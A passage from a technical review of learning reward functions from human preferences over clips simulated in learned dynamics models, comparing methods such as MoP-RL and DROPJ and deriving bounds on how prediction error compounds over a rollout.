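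The 0.53 bits in the first row equal 0.37 in natural units, the value that ReQueST's uncertainty measure gave for two networks with the same probabilities. Both methods compute information gain, ReQueST for the label on a transition and MoP-RL for the choice between two clips. Information gain improves on the variance rule of Christiano and colleagues when the networks nearly agree. If one network gives the first clip a 51% chance and the other 49%, they rank the clips in opposite orders, so the variance is at its maximum, but the information gain is only about 0.0003 bits.

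Bıyık and colleagues tested the rule on people, 15 in two simulated tasks and 12 with a real robot arm. Each participant answered 30 questions in random order, half chosen by volume removal and half by information gain. Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in every task, and in the two simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour learned from those questions. *CRED* (2026) still uses the rule, but also varies the environment, on the grounds that the dynamics determine which trajectories can appear in a query.

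The clips in the 2019 study came from hand-written physics or a real robot, so their dynamics contained no learned error. Neither term of the formula accounts for errors in a clip's dynamics. In the hairpin example, the pair scores well if the reward networks disagree about speed, and the labeller finds the question easy because one car clearly gets further.

### Pre-training on noisy imitations

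Before the first query, MoP-RL can train its reward model to rank less noisy imitations of a few demonstrations above noisier ones. It takes this idea from D-REX but runs the imitations in a dynamics model instead of the real environment. The noise is a fixed probability of taking a uniformly random action at each step. The demonstrations need not be good, but MoP-RL also ranks every one of them above every simulated imitation.

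The ranking by noise assumes that random actions make things worse, which is reasonable for driving or a maze. The second rule always prefers a real recording to a simulated one, which creates a risk specific to learned models. The reward model could learn in part to recognise artefacts of simulation, such as blur, and give rollouts low scores because of them.

### MoP-RL's results and the full interaction bill

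Liu and colleagues compared MoP-RL with PEBBLE on three tasks. PEBBLE is a method from 2021 in which the agent learns by trial and error and the labeller compares clips of its real attempts. Both methods received the same number of answers from an error-free synthetic labeller. In the first task, the agent has to reach the corner of a maze and knows its coordinates. In the second, it sees the same maze only as an image. In the third, a simulated robot arm has to find an itch on a person's arm and scratch it without pressing too hard.

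PEBBLE first explores without preferences, and MoP-RL first collects data for its dynamics model. The table's totals include the trajectories from these initial phases, the rollouts from the preference phase, and any demonstrations.

| Task | Method | Before the queries | During the preference phase | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, coordinates (60 queries) | PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 350 | 100% success |
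| | MoP-RL | 1,000 | 30 | 1,030 | 100% |
| | MoP-RL, 2 demonstrations | 1,000 | 18 | 1,020 | 100% |
| Maze, images (1,000 queries) | PEBBLE | 5,000 | 3,300 | 8,300 | 0% |
| | MoP-RL | 2,000 | 800 | 2,800 | 25% |
| | MoP-RL, 10 demonstrations | 2,000 | 800 | 2,810 | 69% |
| Itch scratching (80 queries) | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | 250 | Reward −46.1 |
| | MoP-RL | 2,500 | 8 | 2,508 | Reward −26.9 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that MoP-RL needs far fewer interactions to learn a reward function. This is true of the preference phase, but in the coordinate maze MoP-RL uses almost three times as many rollouts in total as PEBBLE for one user. Because the dynamics model can be reused, each further user adds 30 rollouts with MoP-RL and 350 with PEBBLE, so MoP-RL needs fewer in total from the fourth user on. PEBBLE's exploratory trajectories don't depend on anyone's preferences either, and if its users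 share them, MoP-RL needs fewer only from the sixth user on.

In itch scratching, MoP-RL reached a better reward than PEBBLE but used ten times as many trajectories. PEBBLE might have matched that reward if given another 2,258 trajectories, but Liu and colleagues do not report a longer run. Each average reward also comes from only four test runs.

The image maze is the only task where MoP-RL both used less data and did better. PEBBLE never reached the goal, but its developers had tested it only on low-dimensional states and Liu and colleagues had to adapt it to images, so the comparison is weak evidence about trial-and-error learning in general. The MoP-RL agent succeeded in 11 of 16 test runs with ten demonstrations and in 4 without them. This difference is easier to interpret because both versions used the same kind of model and the same number of rollouts.

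Liu and colleagues also trained a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, with a dynamics model trained on 5,000 trajectories. An agent rewarded only for novelty collected the dynamics data for this task, the image maze, and itch scratching. The method is safe for real hardware only if somebody can gather thousands of such trajectories safely, and a novelty-seeking agent is a poor choice for that.

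A later comparison suggests that planning with a learned model does not by itself save data. In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a simple planner they describe as conceptually similar to MoP-RL. On ten simulated robot-arm tasks, its success rate averaged 62.6% over training, compared with 60.8% and 61.6% for two trial-and-error methods. The full UBP2 method reached 76.1%. It seeks out plans on which the learned networks disagree, and selects pairs with high predicted reward and high uncertainty for preference queries. Without that rule for selecting pairs, the average fell to 69.3%.

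UBP2 builds its preference queries from segments that the agent has executed, so its results are more relevant to planning and query selection than to simulated queries. When its planner favours a plan whose outcome the dynamics networks disagree about, the agent executes it and the outcome corrects the model. In a simulated query the plan is not executed, so the same preference for uncertainty could fill the queries with the model's errors. Some methods for fixed datasets penalise uncertainty instead.

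### Driving inside the model

DROPJ replaces the search with about five minutes of driving by a person. Someone who understands the task can produce useful situations on purpose, such as a clean turn, a cut corner or a long slide across the grass. Kazantzidis and colleagues tell the user to visit unsafe states deliberately. They found no significant advantage in other ways of choosing pairs over drawing 20-step segments at random, possibly because deliberate driving already supplies most of the variety that selecting pairs by information gain is meant to provide.

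The user needs controls that suit the machine. Arrow keys are enough for a car seen from above, but Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest a hand-tracking device for a robot arm. Several robotics groups have since built such systems. In *RynnWorld-Teleop* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an operator's hand movements drive a video model that generates more than 40 frames per second on one processor. *HapticWorld* (2026) also predicts the forces on the robot's joints and feeds them back to the operator's hands. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) accepts input from a keyboard or a cheap control arm.

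These systems collect demonstrations for a robot to imitate, so their operators try to succeed. Preference queries also need convincing failures, which are harder for the model to simulate. HapticWorld's training data partly meet this need because they include aimless play, in which the operator tips a box halfway and lets it fall back.

### How a safety reason changes the label

A plain preference between two clips doesn't include the user's reason for it. The user may have chosen one clip because the car in the other left the road, or only because that car was slower. *How to train your agent* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2022) introduced justifications, which are reasons attached to a preference. It used them for single actions that a person judged while the agent was running. DROPJ applies them to simulated clips.

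The user first says whether each clip is safe. If only the first is safe, the label μ is 1, and if only the second is safe, it is 0. If neither is safe, μ is 0.5, even when one car touches the verge and the other drives through a field. The user gives a preference only when both clips are safe, and μ is then 0.75 if they prefer the first, 0.25 if they prefer the second, or 0.5 for a tie. Each query takes 7.9 seconds on average, compared with 7.1 seconds for plain preferences.

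With a label of 0.75, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the reward model predicts a probability of exactly 0.75, which corresponds to a gap in return of ln 3, or about 1.1. With a label of 1, a larger gap always lowers the loss a little further. Training therefore favors a modest difference in return for an ordinary preference, but as large a difference as the network can fit for a safety judgement.

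Kazantzidis and colleagues present this as a theorem that the reward model will prioritise safety. Their proof compares gradient sizes. When the predicted probability is 0.5, a safety label produces a gradient of size 0.5 and an ordinary label one of 0.25. This ordering holds only for predictions near 0.5. At a predicted probability of 0.9, the ordinary label has the larger gradient (0.15 against 0.1), though it now reduces the gap. The proof explains why training favours safety, but it does not limit how often the trained car leaves the road.

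In the hairpin example, both simulated cars stay on the tarmac, so the user marks both clips as safe and prefers the faster one. The label is 0.75, compared with 1 for a plain preference. The justification halves the initial push towards the dangerous action but can't reverse it, because neither clip shows the danger.

### Drives compared with optimised rollouts

Kazantzidis and colleagues ran ReQueST on the same dynamics model and found that each 50-step segment took 3 minutes and 14 seconds to compute. The best ReQueST model needed 75 segments, which took four hours of waiting and 102 minutes of labelling. The best DROPJ model took five minutes of driving and 66 minutes of answering queries.

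To test the source of the clips separately from the type of answer, they also had the user label segments of the drives as good, unsafe or neutral, as in ReQueST. These segments scored 25.64 on a diversity measure, and ReQueST's scored 14.38. The measure slides a window along a segment, treats the states in it as vectors and computes a determinant that is close to zero when the vectors point in similar directions. It therefore measures how much the scene changes within a clip. A clip of a stationary car, like the novelty query that Reddy and colleagues obtained, would score low however much it differed from earlier clips. A two-dimensional map of all the states gives better evidence of variety between clips. The drives spread widely on this map, while ReQueST's segments formed tighter clusters, including a few in regions that the drives did not reach.

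The average return was higher with the drives at every number of labels. For the best model from each source, a one-sided test of the difference gave p = 0.0605, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and a two-sided test would roughly double the p-value. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues called the gain significant in *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, an earlier conference version of the study. The time on the grass did not differ. Using the drives certainly saved computing time and probably improved the driving.

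After the user had spent 20 minutes on each method, preferences did considerably better than labels. Part of the gap may be specific to this game. A "good" label meant the car had reached a new patch of track, but the decoded images didn't show the patches clearly, so the user had to infer progress from the accelerator and the approaching bend. Choosing the car that got further didn't require this guess. The methods also differed in segment length and planning horizon, which could have contributed to the gap.

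### Return against time on the grass

The conference version reports results for different weights on ordinary preferences, with the weight on safety judgements fixed at 1. The ceiling for comparison was a return of about 2,800, reached by an agent that learned by trial and error from the game's true reward, after some 50,000 steps on the grass during training.

| Weight of an ordinary preference | Average return | Share of steps on the grass |
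|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1,986 | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 2,097 | 0.0% |
| 0.9 | 2,034 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2,423 | 6.3% |

In the last row, safety judgements have no extra weight, and the car drives faster but runs wide in the bends. With a weight of 0.75, it slows down for the bends. Kazantzidis and colleagues compared DROPJ with plain preferences that allowed ties and found significant differences in both the return (p = 0.006) and the grass measure (p = 0.02). They suggest the faster version for a race and the slower one for a city centre.

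They then added potholes and other cars to the game, with a separate weight for each hazard. If a clip showed several hazards, only the most serious one set the label. This version needed 60 drives and 1,500 queries, partly because the model garbled more clips, which the user had to skip. When the weight for grass fell from 1 to 0.98, the car hit almost no potholes and no other cars, but it drove on the grass more often. When the weight for collisions fell to 0.98, the car hit more potholes as well as more cars, because a collision often knocked it into a pothole. The weights are easy to set only when the hazards are independent.

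### Wrong answers

Kazantzidis and colleagues corrupted the answers used to train their best reward models to test how much error each method could tolerate. They called a query critical if at least one of its clips showed something unsafe. When they changed 60% of the answers to non-critical queries, performance with plain preferences got much worse, while DROPJ lost a little return and stayed off the grass. With DROPJ, an error on a non-critical query can move the label only between 0.25 and 0.75. Wrong answers to critical queries did far more damage. DROPJ tolerated them to some extent up to an error rate of 10%, but its performance collapsed after 15%, and the other methods also failed.

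The two percentages refer to groups of different sizes. In a set of 600 queries given to two people, 325 were critical, 103 were non-critical, and both people skipped the rest. In a set like that, 60% of the non-critical answers is about 62, and 15% of the critical answers is about 49. DROPJ can therefore tolerate several dozen mistakes about speed and style, but not a similar number about safety.

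The corrupted answers were also scattered at random, whereas a dynamics model that gets hairpins wrong would make errors in the same place every time, and the user would have no reason to doubt them. Kazantzidis and colleagues propose asking the user to check any answer that disagrees with an ensemble of reward models trained on correct answers. In a preliminary test this caught obvious mistakes, but it can't catch an error that the ensemble and the user share.

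### Dynamics models trained on 600, 25 and 10 episodes

Kazantzidis and colleagues stopped at 600 recorded episodes because more recordings no longer noticeably reduced prediction error. They then trained two much poorer dynamics models, on 25 and 10 episodes, and repeated the drives and queries inside each. With 10 episodes, the car could do little more than roll forward. With 25, DROPJ lost very little return and stayed almost as safe as before, while plain preferences lost more.

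This is surprising, since the model trained on 25 episodes could barely render a turn. Kazantzidis and colleagues attribute it to the reward model's simple task, which was to learn that the car should stay on the road and avoid the grass. The reward model can still learn that from blurred clips with faulty steering. A reward that depended on how fast the car can take a bend would be harder to learn from such clips.

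The controller probably helped as well. It compared only 15 action sequences, all of them sensible, such as driving straight, turning or braking, so it had little chance of finding one that looked good only because of a flaw in the model. Its predictions were also short, since it planned 15 steps ahead and replanned from a real image every four steps. The cross-entropy method searches much more widely, so the result may not carry over to MoP-RL.

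### One driver and two labellers

The study's "real-user experiments" are an advance on MoP-RL's, which had no human labeller, but only one person provided the original answers. A second person, who understood the instructions equally well, later answered all 600 DROPJ queries and some of the plain ones. The statistical tests compare ten test episodes for the best model of each method, so they measure how much the results vary between tracks, not between people.

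With the second labeller's answers, the car averaged a return of 2,086 and spent no time on the grass, which is close to the original result. When both people answered, they disagreed on 2% of critical queries and 23% of the others. For 210 of the 600 queries, however, at least one of them gave no answer, often because the clip was garbled or ambiguous, so the agreement applies to the clearer clips.

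These results show that the procedure can work for a competent and patient user in a simple game, and that the reward doesn't depend on one labeller's taste. They can't show how long an average user would take or how many mistakes that user would make. They also don't show the effect of differences in driving, because the second labeller judged clips from the first person's drives. If a driver never thought to enter a hairpin at full speed, the queries would not include that situation.

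## How prediction error grows over a rollout

A simulated rollout tends to drift away from what the real environment would do, whether an optimiser, a planner or a person chooses the actions. A dynamics model's one-step error is its error in predicting a single transition from a true state. The error after H steps depends on the one-step error, on H, and on whether the system amplifies or damps small differences. Researchers have derived worst-case bounds for models that predict probabilities and for models that predict a single next state.

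### Models that predict probabilities

If the environment is partly random, for instance because a wet patch might make the car skid, the model outputs a probability for each possible next state. A common measure of its error is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities. If the true chance of a skid is 3% and the model predicts 2%, the total variation distance is 0.01.

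When two distributions have a total variation of e, it is possible to draw a state from each in such a way that the two states are identical with probability 1 − e. Now imagine running the environment and the model side by side, from the same state and with the same actions. As long as both are in the same state, they stay together for another step with probability at least 1 − e. They are still together after H steps with probability at least (1 − e)^H, so

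P(the rollouts have diverged) ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^H ≤ He.

For e = 0.01 and H = 50, the first bound is about 39% and the second is 50%. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses the second bound, capped at 1 because a probability can't be higher.

The error in the return follows from this. Let each reward lie between 0 and r_max. The reward at step t depends on a state that the model reached after t predictions, so it is wrong with probability at most te, and by at most r_max. Adding up the steps from 0 to H − 1 gives

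return error ≤ e · r_max · (0 + 1 + … + (H − 1)) = e · r_max · H(H − 1)/2.

With the same numbers and r_max = 1, the expected return in the model over 50 steps can differ from the true one by up to 12.25, out of a possible 50. At 100 steps the bound is 49.5 out of a possible 100. Doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the bound and doubles it as a share of the possible return.

### The simulation lemma

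Results of this kind go back to the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). The lemma applies to an environment with N states and a model whose transition probabilities and rewards are all within α of the true ones. The model gives a policy's return over T steps to within ε if α is on the order of (ε/(NTG))², where G is the largest possible return.

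Kearns and Singh needed the lemma for an exploring agent, which must determine when it has visited a state often enough for its estimates there to be reliable. The number of visits their guarantee requires grows with the fourth power of NTG/ε. If the other quantities stay fixed, doubling the horizon requires a model four times as accurate and sixteen times as many visits. That is a lot of data, but exponential growth with the horizon would have made long predictions impractical.

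Later versions of the lemma use total variation and give the quadratic bound above. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this bound counts some of the error more than once. It adds a fresh e at every step, even for rollouts that have already diverged. They instead tracked the overlap between the true and predicted distributions, which shrinks by a factor of at most 1 − e per step. For rewards between 0 and 1, their bound on the return error is

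H − (1 − (1 − e)^H)/e,

which is 10.5 in the example instead of 12.25.

This bound cannot be improved without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr constructed a case that reaches it. In a driving version of their case, the real car stays on the road and earns 1 at every step. In the model, the car has a 0.01 probability at each step of moving onto the grass, where it earns nothing and stays for the rest of the rollout. Over 50 steps, the true return is 50 and the model's average return is 39.5.

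The improvement matters more over long horizons. Many methods have no fixed horizon and instead multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with the discount γ just below 1. With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the older bound allows an error of 99 when the highest possible return is 100, so it rules out almost nothing. Lobel and Parr's bound is 49.7. They also note that a policy optimised in the model can fall short of the best real policy by up to twice the bound, because the model's estimated return may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the best one.

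### Models that predict a single next state

Total variation is a poor measure of error for a model that predicts an exact position. If the real car ends up at 10.00 metres and the model predicts 10.01, the two distributions don't overlap, so their total variation is 1, the same as if the prediction were a kilometre off. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) therefore uses the Wasserstein metric, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two exact positions, this is the distance between them, here one centimetre.

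The bound also uses the Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which one step of the dynamics can stretch the distance between two states. If L is 0.9, two cars a metre apart that take the same action are at most 90 centimetres apart after one step. Differences also shrink for a ball rolling to rest in a bowl, but for a pole balanced on its end, a small difference in tilt soon becomes a large one.

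Let d_t be the distance between the real and predicted states after t steps. The next step multiplies this distance by at most L and adds a new error of at most e:

d_(t+1) ≤ L · d_t + e.

Starting from d₀ = 0 and applying this H times gives

d_H ≤ e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = e(L^H − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply eH when L = 1. The table works out the bounds for a one-step error of 0.01. In the last three columns this is one centimetre, and the results are in metres.

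| Horizon | Chance of divergence | Return error (Lobel and Parr) | Distance, L = 0.9 | Distance, L = 1 | Distance, L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.4 of 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 25 | 22% | 2.8 of 25 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 39% | 10.5 of 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 63% | 36.6 of 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1,378 |

At ten steps, the three values of L give similar distances. At fifty, the prediction is off by at most ten centimetres for the smallest L but could be off by more than eleven metres for the largest, even though the one-step error is the same. Asadi and colleagues showed that the bound is tight for linear, deterministic models, so the error can actually grow exponentially.

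The theorem allows the smaller of the environment's and the learned model's Lipschitz constants, but only if the one-step error is at most e in every state, including states that only a faulty rollout would reach. A test on recorded data measures the error only in recorded states, which is enough to derive the bound with the learned model's constant but not with the environment's. A stable environment therefore doesn't guarantee stable rollouts, because ordinary training doesn't limit how strongly a neural network reacts to small changes in its input.

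### True states in training, predicted states in rollouts

The table may be far too optimistic for a model with a one-step error of 0.01 on held-out recordings. Machine learning normally assumes that a model will be used on the same kind of data it was trained on. Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell (2015) point out in *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models* that a rollout breaks this assumption, because each error changes the input to the next prediction. In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) call an input "fake" if it can't occur in the environment. A frame in which the verge has half dissolved into the road would be an example. The model has never been trained on such a frame, and its test error gives no indication of what it will predict next.

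*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) demonstrates this with a simple game called Shooter. The player moves a spaceship along the bottom of the screen and fires at three targets. Each shot costs 1 point, a hit earns 10, and a hit in line with the target's bullseye earns another 10. The bullseyes slide from side to side. The model predicts each pixel from the current image alone, which doesn't show which way the bullseyes are moving, so it can predict everything perfectly except their movement.

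Talvitie found that the model with the lowest possible one-step error was almost useless for planning, even though its defect was in drawing bullseyes and a player can score without aiming at one. The model drew a bullseye wrongly in the second image, which produced a target unlike any in the game. It made more mistakes from there, and within a few steps the targets had usually fallen apart. A second model of the same type makes the same errors when it starts from real images, so a test of one-step error can't distinguish the two. But when the second model is given a malformed target, it predicts a sensible one, so its rollouts recover.

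An average test error also doesn't show where the errors occur. Suppose 99% of the recorded steps are on straights and gentle bends, where the model's total variation error is 0.001, and 1% are in hairpins, where it is 0.5. The average is 0.006. Using that average for every step gives a bound of 26% on the chance that a 50-step rollout diverges. The bound is actually 5% for a rollout on a straight road and 97% for one with five of its steps in a hairpin.

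### Why optimised actions make it worse

A planner visits states in different proportions from those in the recordings. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used the example of a helicopter whose model is fitted to data from near an expert's flight path. If the data rarely cover some region, the model may predict much better results from flying there than the helicopter would get. The policy computed from the model then steers the helicopter toward that region because of this error.

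Ross and Bagnell's bound multiplies the model's average error on the recordings by a mismatch factor, the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in a state and how often the recordings include it. If entering a hairpin at full speed makes up one recorded step in 10,000 but one in 100 of the new policy's steps, the factor is at least 100. Ross and Bagnell also constructed examples in which the bound holds with equality. A later bound by Pace and colleagues, for a learner with a fixed dataset, depends instead on how well the data cover the best policy.

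The rollout with the highest predicted return tends to be one whose return the model overestimates, even if the model is equally accurate everywhere. Suppose all the candidate action sequences have the same true return and the model adds an independent, normally distributed error to each. With the 15 candidates that Kazantzidis and colleagues' controller compared, the best will look better than it is by about 1.7 standard deviations of that error on average. With the 128 that Rahtz and colleagues' planner compared, the average overestimate is about 2.6 standard deviations. An optimiser that follows the gradient of the predicted reward can produce a larger overestimate, since it adjusts the actions to make the error as favourable as it can.

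This affects simulated queries too. Clips generated from random actions contain a roughly typical amount of error. High-reward queries and the late rollouts of a planner such as MoP-RL's are selected for high predicted reward, so they contain disproportionately many errors that favour the car.

### Why rollouts can be better than the bounds

The bounds on the return assume that a 50-step rollout that diverges at step 10 is worthless for the remaining 40 steps. This is true of Lobel and Parr's car, which can never leave the grass, but most environments allow some recovery. For example, a simulated car that drifts slightly wide can return to the middle of the lane. One of Talvitie's bounds accounts for this by counting the error separately at each step, so the steps after a recovery add less error.

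Errors can also cancel. With L = 1 and independent errors of about one centimetre in random directions along the road, the typical distance after 50 steps is 0.01 × √50 metres, or about 7 centimetres. The distance reaches the bound of 50 centimetres only if every error points the same way, which happens when the model has a consistent bias, such as slightly overestimating grip.

The Lipschitz constant is also a worst case, because it is the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between any two states under any action. Differences between states may grow sharply for the half second that a car is at the limit of its grip, then shrink for the rest of the lap. Finally, many errors don't affect the reward. A model that draws the trees in the wrong place has a large error by any measure of image distance, but a labeller who cares about staying on the road can ignore it.

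### Measurements by horizon

In *Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification*, Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues measured how error grew in three datasets, one from a simulated cart balancing a pole and two recorded from a real slot car on a track. They fitted linear models in the standard way, by minimising one-step error, and then refitted them with DaD (Data as Demonstrator), which also trains on the model's own predictions. The figures are root-mean-square errors over all steps up to the horizon. The slot car's position along the track runs from 0 to 1.

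| Dataset | Training | Error over 50 steps | Error over 300 steps | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot car, run 1 | One-step | 0.0125 | 0.541 | 43-fold |
| | DaD | 0.0120 | 0.029 | 2.4-fold |
| Slot car, run 2 | One-step | 0.0073 | 0.0087 | 1.2-fold |
| | DaD | 0.0068 | 0.0079 | 1.2-fold |
| Cart and pole | One-step | 33.5 | 222.9 | 6.7-fold |
| | DaD | 24.3 | 165.4 | 6.8-fold |

In the first slot-car run, the standard model and the DaD model are almost equally accurate over 50 steps. Over 300 steps, the standard model's error grows to more than half the length of the track, while the DaD model is still usable. The difference comes from the largest eigenvalue of each model's transition matrix, which sets how much an error grows per step in the long run. The standard model's eigenvalue was 1.0122, which multiplies an error by 38 over 300 steps. The DaD model's was 0.9986, which reduces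 it by a third. The real slot car doesn't have this instability, so it came entirely from fitting the model to single steps. In the second run, the standard model was already stable, so there was little for DaD to improve.

These models track only a few variables. Neural networks trained on little data can fail much sooner. In experiments from 2026, *RENEW* started with networks trained on 500 recorded transitions each, which correctly predicted 87.6% of the transitions in a 10-by-10 maze. If errors occurred at that average rate throughout a rollout, the chance of it being entirely correct would be 52% after 5 steps, 27% after 10 and 7% after 20. The maze is deterministic and a wrong prediction can put the agent on the other side of a wall, so many of these errors would spoil a clip.

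Video models learn from far more data, but they also drift over long rollouts, as SafeDojo's does. Measuring this drift is harder than it is for a slot car. Researchers usually give the model a recorded starting point and the recorded actions, then compare each predicted frame with the recorded one. If the world has any randomness, even a perfect model's predictions would move away from the recording, because a different sequence of events was equally possible. A growing difference between frames may therefore overstate the drift, so researchers also have to watch the clips. Rahtz and colleagues compared frames and watched clips, and they also steered through the model by keyboard to try things that were not in the test recordings, such as walking backwards off the edge.

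### Training on longer predictions

The trouble starts when the model receives its own predictions, so one remedy is to train it on them. Talvitie calls this hallucinated replay. The model runs alongside a recorded trajectory, takes its own predicted state as input, and is trained to predict the recorded next state. It learns to return to the correct path after a mistake. DaD does the same and needs no data beyond the original recordings. Talvitie proved that, when the environment is deterministic and the actions are fixed in advance, the model's error when predicting from its own states gives a tighter bound on the return than the ordinary one-step error. Optimised and randomly generated action sequences are fixed in advance, but the actions of a person steering inside the model are not, because the person reacts to the predicted images.

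The method can make a correct model wrong if the environment is random. Talvitie's example is a coin that is tossed once and then stays as it landed. Suppose the recording shows heads and the model's rollout produces tails. The target for the next step is heads, so the training teaches the model that a coin showing tails can turn over by itself. The same would happen to a driving model if other cars made unpredictable turns.

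Longer predictions also take more memory and computation, because computing the gradient requires keeping track of every intermediate step. Rahtz and colleagues, whose loss covered predictions up to 150 steps ahead, saved memory by decoding only ten of those steps into images. Venkatraman and colleagues mention that the gradient can also shrink exponentially with the number of steps.

Asadi and colleagues (2019) proposed a model that never takes a predicted state as input. It has a separate function for each horizon. The first predicts one step ahead, the second predicts two steps ahead from the same true starting state and a pair of actions, and so on. In three standard control tasks, with horizons of up to 8, this model sped up an agent's learning at least as much as a one-step model did. Training H functions takes H times as much computation, though the full experiments took less than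 twice as long. Another drawback for clips is that each frame is predicted separately from the starting state, so frame 20 may not follow smoothly from frame 19.

A model can also predict the return directly, without simulating any states. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* shows that the error bound then depends only on the error of that one prediction and not on the horizon. A planner can use such a model, but it produces no rollout for a labeller to watch.

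Training can also limit the model's Lipschitz constant. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the quadratic growth of error a major issue and attributes it mainly to fitting models without this constraint. But a smooth model can't represent abrupt events. A few centimetres can determine whether a car hits a post or misses it, and a model with a low constant has to predict nearly the same outcome for both.

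### Short branches, ensembles and stopping rules

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), which keeps the one-step model but shortens the rollouts. It starts a short rollout, or branch, from each of many states that the agent has visited. With e = 0.01, a 10-step branch has at most a 10% chance of diverging. Five such branches have a combined return error of at most 2.2, compared with 10.5 for a single 50-step rollout, because each branch starts again from a true state.

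MBPO can use short branches because it also learns a value function, which estimates the rewards after the branch ends, whereas a labeller has only the clip to judge by. Branches also have to start from states in the recorded data. A branch that started with the car entering a hairpin at full speed would show the outcome within a few steps, but the recordings don't contain that state if nobody ever drove that way.

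A probabilistic ensemble, such as the one Chua and colleagues used, consists of networks that each output a distribution over next states. Disagreement between the networks shows where the predictions become unreliable, though the rollout is no shorter. A planner can run the same actions through several networks and average the returns, which makes it less likely to rely on one network's mistake. Training and running five networks takes five times as much computation as one. Averaging is less useful for making clips because five different frames average to a blur, so the program has to choose one network's version to show. If the networks all learned from gentle bends, they may also all wrongly predict that the car will hold the road in a sharp one.

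Disagreement can also be used to decide when to stop a rollout. MOReL, a method for learning from fixed datasets, does this once the disagreement exceeds a threshold. This causes two problems for preference queries. A rollout towards a dangerous situation tends to stop just before the danger, because that is where the data run out. The clips in a pair may also differ in length, which makes the comparison depend on the reward's undetermined zero point. Cutting both clips to the length of the shorter one fixes the difference in length but makes the first problem worse, because the longer clip then stops even earlier.

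Ross and Bagnell's remedy is to collect more data in the states the policy visits. In each round, they take half of the new transitions from an exploration distribution, such as an expert's flights, and half from running the current policy, then refit the model to all the data collected so far. The resulting guarantee no longer depends on the mismatch between the recordings and the learned policy. This is probably the most reliable of these remedies, but it requires flying the faulty policy on the real helicopter, which simulated queries are meant to avoid.

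### How long a clip should be

The apple-collection trial and Kazantzidis and colleagues' ReQueST experiment on Car Racing both used 50-step clips, while DROPJ used 20-step segments. With a one-step error of e = 0.01, the chance of divergence is at most 18% over 20 steps and 39% over 50. Over a full 900-step episode of the apple game, the bound is above 99.9%. Keeping the bound at 10% requires a one-step error of at most 0.0021 for a 50-step clip and 0.00012 for an episode. The smaller bound for short clips explains how Rahtz and colleagues could get useful answers from dynamics models that didn't stay coherent for an entire episode.

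But 50 steps of the apple game last only 0.8 seconds. This is enough to see whether the agent is moving towards an apple or the edge, but other consequences take longer to appear. Suppose the driving model also runs at 60 steps per second, and the car approaches the hairpin at 20 metres per second from 30 metres away. After 50 steps it has travelled 17 metres, so the labeller compares a fast car with a braking car before either has reached the bend. Even a perfect dynamics model would not help, because the clip ends before the mistake has any effect. A two-second clip would include the bend, but it needs 120 steps, for which the bound on divergence is 70%.

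A labeller who knows how cars behave may still prefer the braking car because they can predict what happens after the clip ends. Their answer then depends on that prediction, but the reward model is trained as if the answer depended only on the rewards within the clip. Another labeller may judge only what is on the screen. Instructions such as the apple trial's rule about edges can make labellers more consistent.

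Another option is to use larger time steps. A model that predicts every fifth frame covers the two seconds in 24 steps instead of 120, but the clip is jerkier, and the total error falls only if the error per step grows less than fivefold. *RENEW* used single transitions to avoid accumulated error entirely. This suits its question of whether a transition looks realistic, though longer segments may be necessary if the environment changes slowly. Judging which behaviour is better usually requires more context.

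Short clips can be enough if the reward model learns from some of them that grass is bad and the planner works out which actions lead onto it. The dynamics model then has to predict the delayed consequence during planning instead of during the query. Rahtz and colleagues' planner looked 100 steps ahead, twice the length of a clip, so the agent's choices depended on predictions further into the rollout than any the contractors had judged.

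## What an inaccurate rollout does to the label and the learned reward

The labeller who prefers the clip of the car taking the hairpin at full speed has judged the clips correctly, because both cars stay on the road and the faster one gets further. The error came from the dynamics model, which should have predicted that the faster car would run onto the grass. How much harm the label does depends on what the reward model learns from it and on which dynamics model the agent later plans with.

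### When a label on an impossible rollout is still valid

The Bradley–Terry formula uses the returns of the two clips and ignores how the clips came about. Someone who prefers a picture of a car on the road to a picture of a car in a ditch has revealed something about roads and ditches, even if no car could have got from one frame to the next. The argument that such an answer is sound evidence needs three premises:

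1. The labeller judges only what the clip shows.
2. The labeller's true reward depends only on what the clip shows.
3. The reward model gets the same information as the labeller during training, and the same kind of input when an agent uses it.

If all of them hold, the probability of each answer depends only on the true reward of the states on screen. Enough varied answers will then recover the differences in reward between those states, however inaccurate the dynamics model is.

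Reddy and colleagues' navigation experiment meets these conditions. A state was a position on a map, and the synthetic labeller checked only whether a transition ended in the goal, in the trap or elsewhere. The reward model received the same coordinates. Each query was a single jump from the starting corner to a point that the optimiser chose. The agent could move at most 0.01 units per step on a map one unit wide, so a jump to the opposite corner was about 140 times the longest possible step. The reward model still learned to classify every unsafe state as unsafe.

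### Labellers who fill in what the picture lacks

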